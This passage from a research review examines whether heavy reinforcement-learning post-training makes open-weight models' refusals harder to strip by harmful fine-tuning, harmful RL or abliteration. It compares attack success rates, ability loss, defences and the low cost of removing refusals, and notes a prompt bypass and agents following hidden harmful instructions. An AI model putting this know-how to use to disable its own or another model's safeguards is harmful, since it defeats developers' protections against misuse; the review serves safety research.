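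Hossain and colleagues are similarly cautious. They say there "might be some improvement" in tamper resistance, which they attribute to both more refusals and lower-quality answers. They found that the base and post-trained Llama 3 8B models refused at similar rates, but the post-trained model gave better answers to harmful requests. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful to someone who has removed its refusals.

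Low ability can look like robustness in other comparisons too. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 after the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two refused at nearly the same rate, but the smaller model was worse at answering.

Researchers also read ten replies from some of the models before and after one of the attacks. Before the attack, five of Qwen3-4B's replies were refusals and the other five were incoherent. Ten replies are too few for a firm conclusion, but Qwen3-4B normally writes fluently, so this much incoherence suggests that the test set-up did not suit it. That could have lowered the scores of the post-trained Qwen3 models for reasons unrelated to safety.

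### The one *TamperBench* model with heavy RL of its own

It would be a mistake to credit RL with whatever advantage the small Qwen3 models have, since Alibaba mainly distilled them from larger ones.

Qwen3-32B did have RL training. Hossain and colleagues tested it and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, in a smaller set of experiments. They fine-tuned with LoRA on just 64 harmful examples and tried 30 combinations of settings. They also tried jailbreak-tuning on Qwen3-32B.

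| Model | RL for reasoning | LoRA, 64 harmful examples | Jailbreak-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no, mainly distilled | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | no | 0.83 | not compared |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | no | 0.93 | not compared |

Qwen3-32B's 0.86 may be the paper's most useful result for testing the hypothesis. If heavy RL made refusals hard to remove, this model should have needed thousands of examples, but 64 were enough. Removing most of Llama 2-Chat's refusals in 2023 took about as many. The number of training steps may have been larger, since attackers can train on the same examples repeatedly.

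Qwen3-32B ended up 0.07 below Llama-3-70B-Instruct. This gap could reflect slight resistance, the difference in size, the different safety training at Alibaba and Meta, or the quality of the answers. Hossain and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and did not test a version of Qwen3-32B without the RL.

### Ministral 3, with and without reasoning training

In the Microsoft study, *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) attacked models with RL, as OpenAI did when it removed refusals from gpt-oss. They rewarded each model for complying with harmful requests, with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1. They ran the attack once with a standard set of harmful requests and once with a single request. Neither version needed example answers, because the models wrote their own.

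The study's main score multiplies the attack success rate by the share of ability that the model kept. Across all 15 models, it averaged 81% with the full set of requests and 79% with a single request, compared with 69% for abliteration. The models have 7 to 20 billion parameters, and most of the reasoning models are distilled, including three from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen3 family.

One exception is gpt-oss-20b. After RL on one request, it answered 93% of the requests on Sorry-Bench, a test set with dozens of categories of harm, up from 13%. Its StrongREJECT result rose from almost nothing to only 46%, the lowest of the 15 models for this attack. Sorry-Bench measures only whether a model complies, so the gap might mean that gpt-oss-20b complied but could offer little useful information, perhaps because of OpenAI's data filtering.

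The weaker result is not good evidence that RL protected the model. When Russinovich and colleagues trained the model on the full set of requests, it scored 61% on StrongREJECT, close to the other models' scores. Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model with no reasoning training, scored 42% after the same attack. Scores in this range seem to depend a good deal on the particular training run.

The study's most useful comparison for this question comes from Ministral 3, a family of small models from the French company Mistral. Mistral offers each size in an "instruct" version, for ordinary chat, and a "reasoning" version. The two versions match far more closely in size, design and pre-training than models from different companies do. The table shows attack success on the two tests as percentages.

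| Model | Sorry-Bench: before | One request | Full set | StrongREJECT: before | One request | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B instruct | 30.5 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 7.6 | 61.2 | 76.0 |
| 8B reasoning | 50.5 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 11.3 | 53.1 | 66.1 |
| 14B instruct | 30.2 | 88.4 | 93.2 | 6.4 | 69.0 | 70.4 |
| 14B reasoning | 75.9 | 90.9 | 97.3 | 25.0 | 56.5 | 64.6 |

Before the attack, both reasoning models complied more often than their instruct counterparts, so the attack had fewer refusals to remove. Afterwards, the 8B reasoning model complied about 10 points less often than the 8B instruct model on Sorry-Bench, but the 14B reasoning model complied slightly more often than its counterpart. Only the 8B result is consistent with the hypothesis, and a change of random seed could produce either difference.

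The StrongREJECT results are more consistent. The reasoning version scored 6 to 12 points lower than the instruct version in all four comparisons. Taken alone, this would suggest that reasoning training made the models slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

The models' math scores cast doubt on that reading. Before any attack, the 8B instruct model scored 85% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while the 8B reasoning model scored 35%. The 14B instruct and reasoning models scored 85% and 55%. A model trained to reason should not be so much worse at simple arithmetic, so the testing software probably cut off the reasoning models' replies or failed to find their final answers. The same fault would make their harmful answers look incomplete and lower their StrongREJECT scores.

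The graders' results differ so sharply on some models that they need careful interpretation. After abliteration, the 14B reasoning model scored 24% on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give. One grader counted 98% of its replies to another set of harmful requests as successful attacks, while the Sorry-Bench grader counted fewer than 1%. The editing had evidently ruined the model, and the first grader was counting useless text as successful attacks.

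These comparisons also didn't give each model the same amount of training. Russinovich and colleagues adjusted the settings for each model family and stopped each run based on the model's scores. Training on a single request took between 1 and 10 passes, and they do not break this down by model. A model that resisted ten times as long would have trained for longer and ended with the same result.

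They did vary the number of requests for gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, repeatedly halving the training set until one request was left. All three attacks stayed effective at every size. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much RL training a model has received, since the model can generate many answers to the same request and learn from each batch. Training steps or computing time would be better measures.

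### A fairer test that nobody has published

The models for a much better experiment are already available. Ai2 has released versions of its 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model from every stage of post-training. The usual sequence is SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL. The two main branches are "Instruct" for chat and "Think" for reasoning. Several "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base model to RL.

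*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the RL stage of the Think branch used about 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Researchers could fine-tune the checkpoints from before and after that stage on the same harmful examples and see which stopped refusing first. Each available pair of checkpoints would isolate a slightly different factor.

| Pair of OLMo 3 models | What differs | Main limitation |
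|---|---|---|
| Think before and after RL | one stage of RL on a reasoning model | only one amount of RL |
| Instruct before and after RL | one stage of RL on a chat model | the chat model began from the Think branch's SFT model |
| RL-Zero for mathematics and its longer-trained 3.1 version | number of RL steps | neither had SFT or DPO, so there may be few refusals to remove |

Comparing the finished Instruct and Think models would be less informative. The Instruct branch started from a model that had already been through the Think branch's SFT, and was then trained on about 2.2 million more examples with the chains of thought removed. It is a reasoning model retrained for chat, so any difference between the two branches could come from those examples.

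As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a fine-tuning attack across these stages. Latif and colleagues did measure how safe twelve of the OLMo 3 models are before any attack, which shows how much the starting points differ. On Sorry-Bench, the base model's final answers were unsafe 39.0% of the time. After SFT, the rate was 3.0% for Instruct and 8.9% for Think. DPO raised it in both branches, and RL then lowered it to 3.9% for Instruct and 7.6% for Think.

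The Think models before and after the RL stage therefore start from different unsafe rates, but the gap is small enough to correct for. The RL-Zero models are much harder to compare because their starting rates ranged from 10.3% for the one trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. If a researcher attacked both and compared only their final scores, the difference would mostly reflect their starting rates.

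A similar experiment on pre-training shows that such tests are practical. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) applies the same abliteration to checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differ in their safety pre-training data. Adding refusals to that data reduced the effect of the attack. Because the base model, size and attack were the same, the difference between checkpoints is much easier to attribute to training data than a difference between Qwen3 and Llama.

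### What measurable resistance looks like

Some models resist fine-tuning for longer because their developers trained them to. Researchers can use these models to check their tests, since a test that can't detect a working defence can't rule out an effect of RL either.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model so that it still refuses harmful requests afterward. Hossain and colleagues tested the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers had released. After the malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests, while the ordinary version refused 10%. This 28-point gap is far larger than the six points that separated Qwen3-4B from its base model, so *TamperBench* can detect strong resistance.

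The TAR model's resistance came with a large loss of capability. Before any attack, the model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but a grader that allowed for this still scored it at only 24%, so a developer could hardly release it as an assistant.

The effect of a defence is easier to see under a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues also tested Booster, which penalises a model during safety training if one step of harmful fine-tuning would teach it much. They limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. With tuned settings, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, no tuned version of either defence kept the score below 0.82.

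The invented example has the same pattern, with a large difference at a low dose and almost none at a high one. If researchers had tested Booster only at a high dose, they would have concluded that it did nothing. Heavy RL could also have an effect that shows up only at low doses, but the published comparisons of reasoning models include very little evidence at doses low enough to tell.

Resistance to fine-tuning also does not guarantee resistance to other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration on Llama models protected by TAR or by SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. The table shows the attack success rate (%) before and after abliteration.

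| Defence | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary safety training only | 15 → 68 | 16 → 59 | 13 → 85 |
| SEAM | 5 → 38 | 3 → 41 | 2 → 73 |
| TAR | 4 → 16 | 6 → 22 | 5 → 26 |

SEAM's protection mostly disappeared in the 8B model because there was no harmful fine-tuning to trigger it. TAR held up much better, but both defences tended to make the models worse at following ordinary instructions. The scoring also favoured the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the edit on the 8B models and counted a request as answered if any variant worked. With one variant chosen in advance, the share of requests answered was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

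The longest-lasting protection so far comes from leaving knowledge out of a model altogether. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained without text on biological risks resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. The best defences added after pre-training last several hundred steps when outsiders test them, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

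Filtering does not protect refusals, though. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt, and filtering offers no protection on subjects the developer left in, such as phishing or harassment.

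## Does removing refusals cost a reasoning model its abilities?

Heavy RL could protect a model indirectly. A reasoning model is useful, to misusers and everyone else, because of the long chain of thought it learned in training. If the fine-tuning that removes refusals also destroys that skill, the misuser gets a compliant model that reasons no better than an older chat model. Under the definition of fine-tuning robustness, the model would count as robust even though its refusals were gone.

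Damage to reasoning can work as a barrier to removing refusals only if every practical removal method causes it, because an attacker can pick one that spares the reasoning. In published experiments, some methods clearly damaged reasoning, but others did almost no damage.

### Two damaged models

One version of FAR.AI's attack on R1-Distill-Llama-70B stopped the model from reasoning and made its answers worse. FAR.AI reported a different version instead, which still scored above 80% for harmfulness.

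Qwen3-8B lost more of its ability. Hossain and colleagues retrained all of its weights and searched for the settings that gave the highest StrongREJECT score, without limiting how much ability the model could lose. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score roughly 10%. The resulting model would be of little use to a misuser, even if it complied with harmful requests.

Those were the most harmful settings, but others worked almost as well. Jailbreak-tuning still raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score to 0.89 when the loss of ability was limited to 10%. The limit mattered more for some smaller models. When Hossain and colleagues loosened it to 20%, the scores of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B rose sharply, so an attacker who wanted the most harmful version of either model had to accept some loss of ability.

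### The same models attacked by SFT and by RL

How much ability a model loses depends heavily on the method of attack. In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked three ordinary chat models with harmful SFT and with harmful RL, in which a scoring model rewarded harmful answers. Both attacks ran on the same hardware and took similar amounts of time, between 1 and 1.83 GPU-hours each. Because SFT is sensitive to how far each step moves the weights, they ran it at three step sizes.

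The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as percentages. "Unsafe replies" is the share of replies to the StrongREJECT questions that a classifier judged unsafe, not a StrongREJECT score. MATH problems are harder than GSM8K problems. WMDP-evil is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, reworded to give each question an openly malicious purpose.

| Attack | Unsafe replies | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
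|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.8 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 | 15.0 |
| SFT, gentle | 30.0 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 | 30.4 |
| SFT, medium | 65.5 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| SFT, strong | 68.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 45.8 | 11.8 |
| RL | 78.6 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 57.1 | 65.3 |

The gentle version of SFT kept the model's abilities but left most of its refusals in place, while the stronger versions removed more refusals but seriously damaged those abilities. RL produced the most unsafe replies and caused no measurable loss of ability. (Each maths test used 500 problems, so a change of two points is within the noise.) The 3B Qwen model showed the same pattern. RL raised its unsafe replies to about 73% and lowered its GSM8K score only from 81.0% to 78.8%, while medium SFT raised unsafe replies to 65% and cut the GSM8K score to 36.4%.

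The third model, Ministral-8B, shows that SFT can make a model much less safe without badly damaging its abilities. Gentle SFT alone raised its unsafe replies from 20% to 69%. Its GSM8K score hardly moved, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 42.6% to 38.6%, a relative loss of about 9%, which would have been within *TamperBench*'s limit.

The comparison probably also makes SFT look more damaging than it has to be. Feng and colleagues matched the two attacks on computing time, so SFT made two passes through 15,000 harmful answers, while RL used 4,000 requests. In 2023, just 100 examples were enough to overcome Llama 2-Chat 13B's refusals with almost no loss of ability. A much smaller SFT run might have removed the Qwen models' refusals before it hurt their mathematics.

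The maths scores suggest that the 7B model kept some of its ability. After medium SFT, it lost 56 points on GSM8K but only 9 on the harder MATH problems. A model that had forgotten how to do mathematics should fail the hard problems first. More likely, the training changed how the model replied, perhaps by teaching it to skip its working on questions that looked easy, and a lost habit is easier to restore than a lost skill.

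None of these three is a reasoning model. In a smaller test, Feng and colleagues used harmful RL on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and its share of unsafe replies rose from 37% to 70%. They also list maths scores for this model but don't say whether they measured them before or after the attack, so the test doesn't show whether the model kept its reasoning ability.

### Why a model's own answers do less damage

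The same difference between SFT and RL appears when the new task is harmless. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of runs of each method. At the same level of success on the new task, the RL versions had kept nearly all of their older skills, while the SFT versions had lost many.

They looked for a quantity that would predict the loss, and the best one was how much the model's behaviour had shifted on the new task:

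*shift = average over new-task questions of KL(original model, fine-tuned model)*.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities diverges from another. It is zero when fine-tuning leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. It explained 71% for the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

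RL tends to keep the shift small because it works on answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if one samples a model's answers and keeps only the successful ones, the result is closer to the original model than any other way of always succeeding. The distance works out as

*KL(successful answers, original model) = −ln(original success rate)*.

If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, that is −ln 0.05, or about 3. Suppose that SFT instead makes the model reproduce one particular answer from outside, which the model would have written once in a billion attempts. The distance is then about 21. (This formula takes the KL in the opposite direction from the forgetting rule, but in the toy experiment the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.)

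The same argument plausibly applies to refusals. When a safety-trained model occasionally complies, it uses its own style and chain of thought. RL makes those replies more common and should change little else. Training on short outside answers that contain no reasoning pulls the model away from its usual way of working, which may be why the FAR.AI model stopped reasoning. This is an extrapolation, though, since Shenfeld and colleagues studied harmless tasks on small models and say they don't know how the rule behaves at the largest scales.

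Other training methods can limit forgetting as well as RL does. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a version that rewarded right answers without penalising wrong ones, and it caused as little forgetting as full RL. In their toy model, SFT on labels calculated to shift the model least caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained model matched RL. Forgetting depends on how close the training text is to what the model would have written anyway, so the cost and difficulty of running RL are not a barrier either.

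Adding refusals to a reasoning model can also weaken its reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a "safety tax", in which a model loses some reasoning ability as it regains its safety, and reduces this loss by training the model on safety reasoning that the model wrote itself. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that SFT for safety degraded reasoning, while RL improved both safety and reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports avoiding the loss with SFT alone, by training only a LoRA add-on. LoRA helped less in the attacks by Feng and colleagues, where the 7B model scored 49.6% on GSM8K after medium SFT with LoRA, compared with 33.2% without it and 89.4% originally. Whether refusals are being added or removed, the loss in reasoning depends heavily on the method, which suggests that refusing and reasoning are not tightly linked.

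### Agents

Fine-tuning could damage more abilities in an agent than in a chatbot, since an agent must use tools correctly over many steps. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful RL through a commercial service that lets customers supply their own tasks and rewards, and put the cost of such an attack at as little as $20. One of the models was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained with heavy RL. Its harmfulness on HarmBench, as scored by another model, rose from 0.3% to 79.2%. Its chain of thought also switched from planning a refusal to planning an answer, although the reward was based only on the final answers.

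Huang and colleagues write that four other research groups also found that, in agents, harmful RL damages safety more than harmful SFT does while preserving ability. This overstates the agreement, because one of the four, *TokenBuncher*, tested question answering and not agents. Huang and colleagues themselves showed that an attacked model could still do skilled work on only one coding task.

Their tests of a defence give a more useful comparison. They trained small models on ordinary agent tasks with harmful requests mixed in, once without the defence and once with it. The defence blocked most of the harmful learning.

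| Agent task | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, protected | Task accuracy, unprotected | Task accuracy, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic card game | 28.6% | 6.8% | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Simulated household chores | 59.4% | 14.5% | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Online shopping | 61.1% | 22.0% | 62.0% | 61.1% |

The unprotected models became far more harmful and learned their tasks about as well. The largest gap in accuracy, on the card game, is within the variation between runs. However, the models were practising these tasks throughout the attack, so the results show that a model can learn a skill while losing its refusals, which is easier than keeping a skill it no longer practises.

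### Building the loss in on purpose

A developer could try to make removing refusals costly by design, and this is the aim of the defence in *TokenBuncher*. If a model gives practically the same refusal every time, RL has nothing to reinforce. Feng and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that

*size of the RL update ≤ constant × √(entropy)*,

where entropy measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. They therefore train the model to be almost certain of its refusals. They also add a little noise to the words it would otherwise be unlikely to use, so that an attack that pushes it towards those words amplifies the noise and the model starts to break down.

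With this protection, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe replies to only 0.3% of the StrongREJECT questions after harmful RL, and its GSM8K score fell from 87.6% to 68.8%. The defence targets RL. For attackers who begin with SFT, Feng and colleagues combine it with another defence.

Ordinary heavy RL also makes a model's answers less varied, so it might have a similar effect by accident. In the same paper, 1,000 steps of RL on GSM8K steadily lowered the entropy of a model's answers to maths problems. But harmful RL still worked on gpt-oss, which had been through far more RL than that, some of it aimed at refusals. Either its refusals were still varied enough to give RL something to reward, or making a model's maths answers less varied does not do the same to its refusals.

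### What the ability tests can miss

All of these findings depend on tests that may be too easy. Hossain and colleagues justify relying on MMLU-Pro by showing that when its scores fall by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fall by that much in 79–89% of cases. A drop in MMLU-Pro scores is therefore a good warning sign, but this doesn't show that the other abilities are intact whenever MMLU-Pro scores hold steady.

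A single benchmark can miss most of the damage that abliteration does to a model's abilities. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports little damage across its 42 main edited models, whose average scores on five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But an additional edit, adjusted to suit the architecture of Gemma-4-31B, lowered that model's average by 21.4 points. Its score fell by 53 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but by only 9.7 points on the MMLU-Pro exam.

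Tests of single steps could miss even larger losses on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in about 61% of attempts. If fine-tuning lowers per-step accuracy to 98%, the model completes the task in about 36% of attempts, while a test of single steps would show a drop of one percentage point.

Harmfulness scores have the opposite fault, because an answer that is specific, convincing and wrong can score highly even on StrongREJECT. After strong SFT, Qwen2.5-7B gave 68% unsafe replies but scored only 11.8% on WMDP-evil, lower than before the attack and well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. To avoid this problem, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, then used jailbreaks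 to get past the refusals and marked the answers. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. That figure is for jailbreaks and is weak evidence about fine-tuning, but the same design would measure how much reasoning ability a model loses in a fine-tuning attack.

There is little evidence from hard reasoning tests on heavily trained models, but it also suggests that they keep their abilities. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss kept its GPQA scores after losing its refusals, and R1-1776 kept its performance on contest mathematics after losing its political censorship. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests are the most similar to the long tasks with tools that someone misusing a model might want done. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did at least as well on them as the released model, but OpenAI had also trained it on similar challenges, which could have hidden a loss of ability.

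## What is known about the largest and newest open models?

As of December 2026, no known published study has fine-tuned any of the largest open models of 2026 to comply with harmful requests and measured how much training it took. If heavy RL makes refusals hard to remove, the effect should be easiest to see in that year's open models, because their developers have kept increasing RL since R1. Most of the evidence covers how often the unmodified models refuse and what they can do. The study closest to an attack edited the weights of an older trillion-parameter model.

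### What the developers have published

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes RL on general, agent and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to the newsletter post *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the agent training used 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where a model can practise. That is a lot of RL, but the sandbox count can't be converted into a share of training compute, so it can't be compared with R1's 5.5%.

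Neither Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), nor the model card contains a safety evaluation. The card reports refusals on an in-house coding test that includes some cybersecurity tasks, but only for rival models. Out of 80 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10, GPT-5.5 refused three and Claude Fable 5 refused one.

Moonshot gave more attention to hacking risk in K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model was trained with substantially more RL compute than K3, spread across hundreds of task domains. It also describes an unusually frank account of how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. Moonshot made this reduction before publishing the weights, as fears about AI-powered hacking grew, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Like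 the effect of OpenAI's data filtering, the reduction could remain after the model loses its refusals, but only if further training doesn't restore the skill. No published test has checked whether it does.

The most useful safety figures for DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 come from another developer, the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models with up to 375 billion parameters, the institute compared them with K3 and its own largest model. It tested refusals in chat and agent tasks, but only on unmodified models. No fine-tuning test like OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is known for K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2.

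### The government assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran two cybersecurity tests on K3 before Moonshot released the weights. In the test built on flaws in Chrome, K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model in cybersecurity, scored 24%.

The other test, the simulated network attack, had 32 steps and covered about 20 machines. The models started with access to the network. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

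| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| strongest US closed models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts for the best two |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. This is the most important finding for fine-tuning robustness, but it is imprecise. UK AISI / CAISI give no refusal rate, so K3 may have refused occasionally. The test also cannot show whether K3 was more likely to comply than its closed rivals, because the assessors had switched off the rivals' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability.

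The institutes call the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and K3's overall cybersecurity rating is based only on the Chrome test. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its designers had deliberately included. The institutes did not fine-tune K3.

### Why a model that seldom refuses is a poor test

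If K3 agreed to attack a network after being fine-tuned on harmful examples, that would show almost nothing about the fine-tuning, because K3 already attempted such attacks. Statisticians call this a floor effect. When a model's refusal rate starts at or below the level that counts as removal, the fine-tuning dose needed to reach that level is zero, even if its few remaining refusals might have been hard to remove.

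Models that refuse some of the time have a milder form of the problem. *K2-Horizon* ran four models once each on the same harmful agent tasks with the same tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model refused completely.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | K2-Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openly harmful request | 194 | 69.6 | 71.6 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
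| harmful instructions hidden in a web page, file or tool output | 40 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| request that turns harmful over several rounds | 20 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

K3 refused about 135 of the openly harmful tasks, which leaves many refusals for an attack to remove, but it refused only six of the tasks with hidden instructions. A drop from six to three after fine-tuning would halve the rate, but could easily be due to chance. The hidden-instruction tasks also partly measure whether a model notices the hidden text, which is a different skill from declining a request.

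The same models appear much more cautious in chat than in agent tasks. K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96% of a set of harmful requests about people and institutions in the United Arab Emirates. The largest K2-Horizon model averaged 0.976 out of 1 on tests of harmful chat requests but refused only 58.2% of the openly harmful agent tasks. A researcher can therefore leave room to measure a drop in refusals by choosing requests that the model reliably refuses before the attack.

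Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a good model for testing whether fine-tuning removes refusals, because it refuses nearly all direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with just 0.3% of them. A prompt-based bypass raised compliance to as much as 99.4%, so someone who wanted to misuse the model might not bother with fine-tuning.

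### Refusals differ by subject

A single refusal rate can also hide large differences between topics. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied abliteration to 24 open models from ten developers, with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. The researchers, who work for a security company, wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests.

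The largest model they tested was Kimi K2, K3's predecessor. They measured how often it refused 360 requests drawn from published test sets, before and after an edit aimed at cybersecurity.

| Subject | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 88% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 98% | 74% |
| Harassment | 88% | 74% |
| Chemical and biological | 100% | 88% |
| Copyright | 50% | 40% |
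| Other illegal activities | 91% | 85% |

On the researchers' own test set, the same edit cut cybersecurity refusals from 100% to 7%, while K2 still refused every request for explicit content and 44–88% of requests in the other subjects. The edit worked best on requests similar to those used to design it, which probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. Because the effect varied by subject, a fine-tuning study that reported only an overall refusal rate could miss the complete loss of refusals in one subject.

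Size gave little protection. K2's overall refusal rate on the benchmark fell by at most 22.8 percentage points, while that of Mistral-Large, a model about an eighth of its size, did not fall. Qwen3-8B's rate fell by 38.9 points and Qwen3-14B's by only 1.4. GLM-4.7, an earlier relative of GLM-5.2, is hard to classify because the paper describes it as fully resistant in the text but partly susceptible in the list of models.

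The training method seemed to matter more, and the paper's results on this appear to give the hypothesis some support. Models whose safety training used direct preference optimisation lost a median of about 30 points. Hadetskyi and colleagues put the loss for models trained with GRPO, the RL method behind R1, at only 5 to 8 points. But the GRPO group consists entirely of Qwen3 models, and Qwen3-8B's loss of 38.9 points doesn't fit the pattern. The smaller Qwen3 models are also mainly distilled, so the GRPO label describes their own training poorly.

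Models that resist this edit may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that other tools can remove refusals from the resistant models, including Mistral-Large, though these tools remove refusals in every subject at once. Qwen3-32B was only partly susceptible to the edit, yet it lost its refusals in *TamperBench* after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. Hadetskyi and colleagues also counted refusals only by matching phrases.

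### Expensive to train, or hard to change?

A giant model could be harder to strip of its refusals for two reasons, which multiply together:

*cost of removal = examples needed × cost per example*.

Hardware raises the cost per example. The hypothesis is about the number of examples, so a high bill for computing doesn't support it.

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so it would take twenty 80-gigabyte graphics cards just to hold them. Fine-tuning needs more memory. To run the model, Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. At $2 an hour each, 64 would cost $128 an hour, or about $3,100 a day.

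That rules out most hobbyists but not a company or a well-funded criminal group. The attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, with $1 million for computing, could rent 64 such chips for about 325 days. Each token also takes less computation than K3's total size would imply, because K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters at a time, 13 times as many as an 8-billion-parameter model. If K3 needed the same training as Llama 3 8B, which Volkov stripped of its refusals for under $0.50, the arithmetic alone would cost about $6.50. The actual cost would be much higher because most of the chips would be needed to store parameters that any one token doesn't use, rather than because K3's refusals were harder to remove.

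Editing weights is even cheaper. Hadetskyi and colleagues used one machine with eight GPUs and about 600 GPU-hours for all 24 models, including K2, which comes to about $1,200 at the same assumed price.

They also found that K2's refusals were spread more widely through the network than earlier work on smaller models had suggested, so narrow edits had less effect. This spread is a property of the behaviour itself and the best candidate so far for real resistance in a very large model. But a broader edit still worked, and the spread could come from the mixture-of-experts design rather than RL.

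### Modified versions in circulation

Once one person has removed a model's refusals, anyone can copy the modified weights, although they still need the hardware to run them or a hosting company willing to do it. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that versions of leading open models with refusals removed are readily available on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The public "uncensored" versions of K2 refuse between 0% and 20% of harmful requests in every subject, so they are far less selective than the researchers' own edit.

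These versions show that K2 can lose its refusals despite having a trillion parameters. The comparison does not include how much training or editing each version took, or how much ability it lost. No comparable measurement is known for a modified version of K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2.

Researchers could study the effect of the amount of RL more cheaply with the K2-Horizon models. The institute has released checkpoints from every training stage, and its largest model had RL in five domains, none of which was safety: search, knowledge work, tool use, science, and instruction following combined with abstention. Fine-tuning the pre-RL and post-RL checkpoints on the same harmful examples would test whether RL on other subjects protects refusals, provided that the pre-RL checkpoint refuses often enough for a drop to be measurable. The 7-billion-parameter version also had RL, and its weights take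 up only 18 gigabytes.

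## Does reasoning training itself weaken refusals?

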